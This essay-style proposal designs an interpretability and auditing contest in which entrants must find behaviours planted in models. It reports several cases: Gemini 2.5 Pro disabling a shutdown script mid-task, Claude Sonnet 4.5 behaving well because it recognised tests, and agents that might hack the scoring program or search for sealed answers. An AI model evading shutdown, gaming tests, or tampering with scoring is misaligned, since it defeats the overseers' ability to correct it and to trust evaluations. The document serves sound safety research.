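The contest would have three tracks. In the mechanism track, entrants would identify the internal steps planted in small networks. In the auditing track, they would describe any hidden behaviour in the chatbots they are given. The open track would have no fixed target and no ranking. Separate tracks spare the organiser from adding up scores that mean different things, but they also divide a field that produced only four teams in 2025. The organiser should be ready to cancel any track that attracts only one entrant.

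**Fresh models and sealed answers.** The organiser builds new models with new behaviours every year and gives the answers to someone outside the contest to hold. As in CASP, this stops entrants from tuning to known answers. Reusing a list of behaviours would be a serious mistake, because an entrant who knew AuditBench's 14 behaviours and had ten guesses per model could be right 71% of the time without looking at the model. The best tool scored 58%. Even with a new list, some behaviours, such as flattery, are easy to guess, so the organiser should also score a set of popular guesses made without access to any model.

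The drawback is that someone has to build and check all these models. Sheshadri and colleagues found a fault in AuditBench only after their first investigations. In the data for the stronger training against disclosure, about 11% of the examples ended with a user's message instead of the chatbot's reply. Some models learned to invent the user's next message, and did so in 20% of the transcripts the team scanned. The team corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran every experiment. An organiser who discovered such a fault after the deadline would have to void part of the contest, so a full rehearsal is worthwhile. Unlike CASP's organisers, the organisers would also know the sealed answers, so nobody who helped to plant a behaviour should enter or advise an entrant.

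The organiser plants behaviours in at least three ways and announces only two of them, because detectors in the TrojAI programme learned details of how the testers had made the networks. Using several methods makes scores noisier, since some produce models that are much harder to analyse than others. It also doesn't address the possibility that all planted behaviours are unlike natural ones.

**Naturally arising behaviours.** For that reason, some models should have odd behaviours that nobody planted. These have no answer key, but entrants can still make predictions about them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a suitable case, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. Its written reasoning suggested that two conflicting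 instructions had confused it. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. In a contest, entrants would have to predict that result before the organiser ran the test. The weakness is that several explanations may predict the same result, so the organiser has to look for tests on which they differ.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of interpretability methods, including SAEs and probes, on whether they support predictions, and rates none of them better than "maybe". A competition should require predictions, but an entrant could train a second network to make them without learning anything about the model. To prevent this, entrants should submit a one-page explanation, which a reader who has never seen the model uses to predict its behaviour on unseen inputs. The reader could be a person or a fixed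 language model.

The organiser can score the reader's probabilities with the Brier score, which is the average of (p − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 if not. Stanford AIMS's *Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* used this score in autumn 2026 for a related task, predicting whether AI systems would answer questions correctly, without access to their internals. The value of an explanation is then

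gain = Brier score without the page − Brier score with it

Suppose the page claims that a chatbot flatters only users who mention their job. Without the page, the reader gives a probability of 0.5 for each of ten prompts and scores 0.25. With the page, the reader gives 0.9 for the five prompts that mention a job and 0.1 for the other five, and is right about nine of the ten. The score is then (9 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 10, or 0.09, so the gain is 0.16.

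This requires a lot of reading, and it favours explanations that are easy to read. A page that lists what the chatbot does without explaining how could also score well. That is acceptable in the auditing track, where the aim is to know what the model will do. In the mechanism track, the reader should also have to predict what happens when someone overwrites particular activations.

**Baselines and controls.** The organiser runs each automated method on the original networks and on copies with random weights, then publishes both scores, for the reasons given in the previous section. Entrants therefore have to submit working code, and running each method twice roughly doubles the computing bill. This control doesn't work for human investigators, who would notice at once that a chatbot with random weights produces gibberish. The organiser should instead give them some chatbots with nothing planted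 in them.

The organiser should also enter a black-box agent with the same computing budget as the entrants. In the Gemini case, reading and prompting were enough. Someone has to tune this baseline as carefully as entrants tune their methods, or it will be as misleading as the weak baselines in retrieval. White-box methods may lose for years before they win, as their supporters can fairly point out, but researchers can keep developing them after the comparison is published.

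One current contest lets black-box and white-box methods compete. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) asks entrants to estimate a network's average output over random inputs. A black-box method runs the network on many inputs and averages the results, while a white-box method calculates the estimate from the weights. The Alignment Research Center, the research group running the contest, allows both because it wants the best algorithm. The task needs no planted answers or judges, since anyone with enough computing power can approximate the true average. But the networks have random weights, so winning shows skill at calculation and does not yet explain anything a network has learned. The group hopes to adapt the methods to trained networks later.

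**Limited submissions.** Each team gets one final entry per track, plus a weekly score on separate practice models. This limits adaptive overfitting, but a team may find a bug too late to fix it, and organisers make mistakes too. In the estimation contest, a preliminary check rejected valid entries because it used an outdated computing limit, and AIcrowd's *Feedback & Suggestions* page lists nine that the hosts had to regrade. A contest with one final entry therefore needs a format check that entrants can run without limit and that reveals no score. The practice models are meant for newcomers, who learn by trying things, though one could argue that with so few entrants, overfitting is the smaller danger and strict limits mainly hurt newcomers.

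Teams describe their methods and release their code before they appear in the ranking, so that others can learn from them. Stanford's contest requires this of its top ten. It also lets organisers enter for comparison but leaves them out of the final ranking. Language researchers were divided over whether organisers should compete, and this is a sensible answer. Some companies will stay away because of the code rule, possibly including those with the best methods, so the competition could let them enter unranked.

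**Independent assessors.** People who are not competing decide whether a description matches the sealed answer, without knowing who submitted it. They also investigate plausible findings that are not in the answer key, such as the boxing gloves in the SaTML contest. The work is slow and needs experts, and in a field this small most experts are potential entrants. A language model could sort the descriptions first, and people could then check a random sample and every disputed case.

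Under a **retirement rule**, the organiser states in advance when a task will end, for instance when the best entry passes 85% or when the black-box agent matches the best white-box entry two years running. ARC Prize, a contest on visual reasoning puzzles that is unrelated to the Alignment Research Center, offers a precedent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the contest's second set of puzzles, which ended a format that had begun in 2024. The top score was 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier.

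Retiring tasks means that scores from different years can't be compared. Organisers would restore the comparison by keeping the old entries' code and running it on each new set of models, as Cornell did with its search engines. A method can also score highly without people understanding much about why. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) attributes a high-scoring entry to many complementary choices rather than any single component. Before closing a task, the organiser of an interpretability competition should ask for experiments that remove parts of the winning method.

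### How many models

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues, which found that only 16% of 445 papers on language-model benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. An interpretability contest needs these checks because it will have few models.

If a method succeeds on a share p of n independent models, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is

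standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 56 models and a success rate of 55%, the standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 56), or 6.6 percentage points. The standard error of the gap between two methods tested on separate sets of 56 models is √2 times as large, or 9.4 points. The two best tools in AuditBench scored 58.0% and 53.2%, a gap of 4.8 points. Under these assumptions, two equally good tools would differ by at least that much about 60% of the time.

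AuditBench ran each tool 16 times on each model, so its real errors are somewhat smaller. But extra runs reduce only the random variation between runs, not the variation that comes from which models are in the test. If variation between runs made up half of the variance, 16 runs would cut the error from 6.6 points to 4.8, and a million runs would cut it only to 4.7.

Testing both methods on the same models helps more, because the models on which they agree drop out of the comparison. Suppose method A succeeds on 33 of the 56 models and method B on 30, and they disagree on 13, with A winning 8 of those and B winning 5. The standard error of the gap is

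√((d − g²) / n)

where d is the share of models on which they disagree (13/56) and g is the gap (3/56). This gives 6.4 points instead of 9.4. The lead is still only 5.4 points, and 13 tosses of a fair coin would split 8 to 5 or more unevenly 58% of the time.

The problem is worse when models share a behaviour. In AuditBench, four models share each behaviour, and a behaviour that is easy to find in one tends to be easy to find in the others. The default agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but deference to users in only 17. Comparing tools on the same models does not solve this, because a tool's advantage can also depend on the behaviour. An agent that read transcripts from Petri, an automated tester, found deference in 41 runs but animal welfare in only 37. Sheshadri and colleagues chose these two behaviours to illustrate a contrast, so most others are probably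 less extreme.

Statisticians correct for clusters of correlated results with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of models per behaviour and r is the correlation between results on models that share a behaviour. With four models per behaviour and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, so 56 models give about as much statistical precision as 22 independent ones.

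The next table estimates how many models a contest needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real lead at the usual 5% significance level. The estimates assume that methods succeed on about 55% of models and, when methods are tested on the same models, that their results differ on a quarter of them.

| Real lead | Separate models for each method | Same models, one per behaviour | Same models, four per behaviour |
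|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,550 per method | 780 | 1,940 |
| 10 points | 390 per method | 190 | 470 |
| 20 points | 100 per method | 40 | 100 |

A reasonable plan for the auditing track is to build 190 models, each with its own behaviour, and test every method on all of them. The organiser can assign planting methods at random, so that no planting method gets the easy behaviours. Writing 190 distinct behaviours will be hard, and if many are variations on flattery, there will be fewer than 190 independent tests. This plan can't reliably detect leads of about 5 points, so the organiser should publish such entries as tied. Ten entrants also make 45 pairs to compare, so a 5% significance threshold would produce about two false winners even if all ten were equally good. A stricter threshold would require more models.

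### What to reward

Mueller and colleagues write that a benchmark is a claim about what should matter to a field. MIB rewards finding a mechanism and confirming it by intervention. The best argument for rewarding this is that a correct account of the mechanism should still hold in situations nobody has tested. That matters to Hilton and colleagues, who would like to know whether a highly intelligent system would ever undermine human control. Such a system might recognise a staged test and behave well, in which case running it on more inputs would reveal little, but its internals might still reveal any plan to undermine control. However, researchers cannot yet give a complete account of a large model's mechanisms, and it has proved easy for partial accounts to score well on the available measures for the wrong reasons.

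Nanda and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, want to reward interpretability methods for being useful. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), when the field measured progress by how closely an SAE reproduced a model's activations with few active features. SAEs improved on this measure, but the team could not tell how much the improvement mattered. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built on a few SAE features would generalize better to unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. They think they could not have confidently decided to give SAEs less priority without such tests.

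Nanda and colleagues' best example of success comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted the direction in its activations that represented this awareness, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. They had repaired a broken safety test with an incomplete understanding of the model. Nanda and colleagues list Stephen Casper among those who made such arguments before them, and his SaTML contest rewarded methods that helped people find triggers.

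Nanda and colleagues also describe how a usefulness score can fail. A lie detector that catches only a model's explicit admissions could get top marks on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post replying to them, objects that when a field rewards both understanding and practical results, the practical score crowds out understanding. The history of BLEU and of accuracy tables makes that a reasonable fear. But a test of usefulness can also test understanding. Nanda and colleagues count the game of finding a model's hidden goal as such a test, so the auditing track is a good place for the two camps to work together.

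The case for exploration is that nobody can set a task about something nobody has noticed. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the work on Sonnet 4.5, starts from an interesting question and tries many things until it understands what is going on. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a final result but not very helpful along the way. They concede that undirected work may produce the most important insights and that some of the field should do it, but they suspect there is already too much of it, because researchers enjoy it.

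No existing contest would have called for the idea at the center of a dispute in October 2026, or been able to score it. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, re-examined a neuron in an old image classifier that responded to both cars and cats. Researchers had treated such neurons as evidence that networks are tangled. Cammarata argued in a long blog post that this one detects a V shape that cars and cats share, and that networks may be much easier to understand than people thought. Newsroom America (2026) quotes enthusiastic reactions to the post, but also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch.

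The open track could accept such claims without ranking them. An entrant would submit a finding with at least one prediction that could prove it wrong, such as which new images will activate the neuron, and the organiser would test the best submissions in the next round. Findings whose predictions held up could become tasks. The estimation contest's prize for algorithmic contributions is similar. According to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording*, the judges planned to read roughly the top ten entries and look for an analysis of the network that measurably improved the score. But this ties the prize to the leaderboard, which an open track should avoid.

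Auditing deserves most of the money for the two ranked tracks for now, because a wrong description of a chatbot's behaviour is easier to expose than a wrong circuit. That balance could change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has moved from trying to understand models completely towards work that could help safety within 18 months, partly because newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which could make black-box monitoring less reliable. If that trend continues, white-box tools could start to win the auditing track, and faithful accounts of mechanisms would become more useful in practice.

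### Who would pay, and who would enter

Running the investigations need not cost more than it did for AuditBench, which ran 11,648. Ten entries run four times each on 190 models would need 7,600. Building the models would be the larger expense. AuditBench used either 40,000 generated documents or 6,000 conversations to plant a behaviour. Planting 190 behaviours, half with each method, would take 3.8 million documents and 570,000 conversations, and the models would then have to be trained and checked.

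Prizes are a small expense by comparison. The estimation contest offered at least $100,000, and its networks are small enough to run without graphics chips. AI companies would benefit from better auditing tools and could supply computing power, but they would also enter their own methods and might prefer tests that their own models pass. Public agencies and foundations are better placed to pay for the answer key and the assessors, as NIST did for TREC. They would have to commit for several years, since one round can't show progress.

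The largest company teams may not enter, because their researchers now work mostly on urgent problems in their own models, whose internals outsiders can't examine. University groups need publications more than cash, and Stanford's contest offers authorship of the results paper to every team that submits an entry. A lack of computing power would still keep some of these groups out, as it probably did in 2025. A division for smaller models would help, and versions of AuditBench's behaviours are already available in a model with 14 billion parameters, a fifth the size of the main one.

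### When AI agents enter

AI agents lower these barriers. A student with a good coding agent can now build and test more methods in a week than a laboratory once could in a year. Hilton and colleagues encourage the use of agents. They hope that well-defined scores will let language models make progress on the group's core problems, but they are unsure whether people will learn anything general from entries written mostly by AI.

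Agents also make luck a bigger problem. Suppose an agent tries 1,000 equally good methods on 56 practice models, and each method's score has an independent chance error of 6.6 points. The top scorer will look about 21 points better than it is. Methods tested on the same models share some of their luck, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still exceed any likely winning margin. Limits on submissions don't prevent this, because the agent searches on the team's own machines. Scoring the final entry on models that nobody has seen removes this inflation, provided that each team submits only one entry. Organisers would have to verify who is on each team, because one person with many accounts could submit hundreds of agents' entries and win by luck.

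Agents may also attack the scoring. Hilton and colleagues warned entrants that the program that counts computing steps could be hacked, for example by changing numbers held in memory, and made entrants responsible for what their AI systems did. For the second phase, AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* announced that entries could no longer do computation outside the counting program and that the daily limit had dropped from 50 submissions per team to 10. In an interpretability contest, an agent with access to the scoring machine could look for the sealed answers there. The answers should be on a different machine, and entries should run without internet access on fixed hardware for a fixed time, as ARC Prize entries do. Frieder's agents, for instance, had four graphics chips and twelve hours for the second set of puzzles.

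Requiring people to understand every line of an agent's method would be hard to enforce and would exclude some good tools. The explanation the method produces matters more, and the reader's predictions test that explanation regardless of who wrote the code. But if the reader is a language model, an agent can practise against it thousands of times and find phrases that raise the agent's scores without making the explanation more informative. Organisers should keep the choice of reader secret until the deadline and have people make some of the same predictions using the same explanations.
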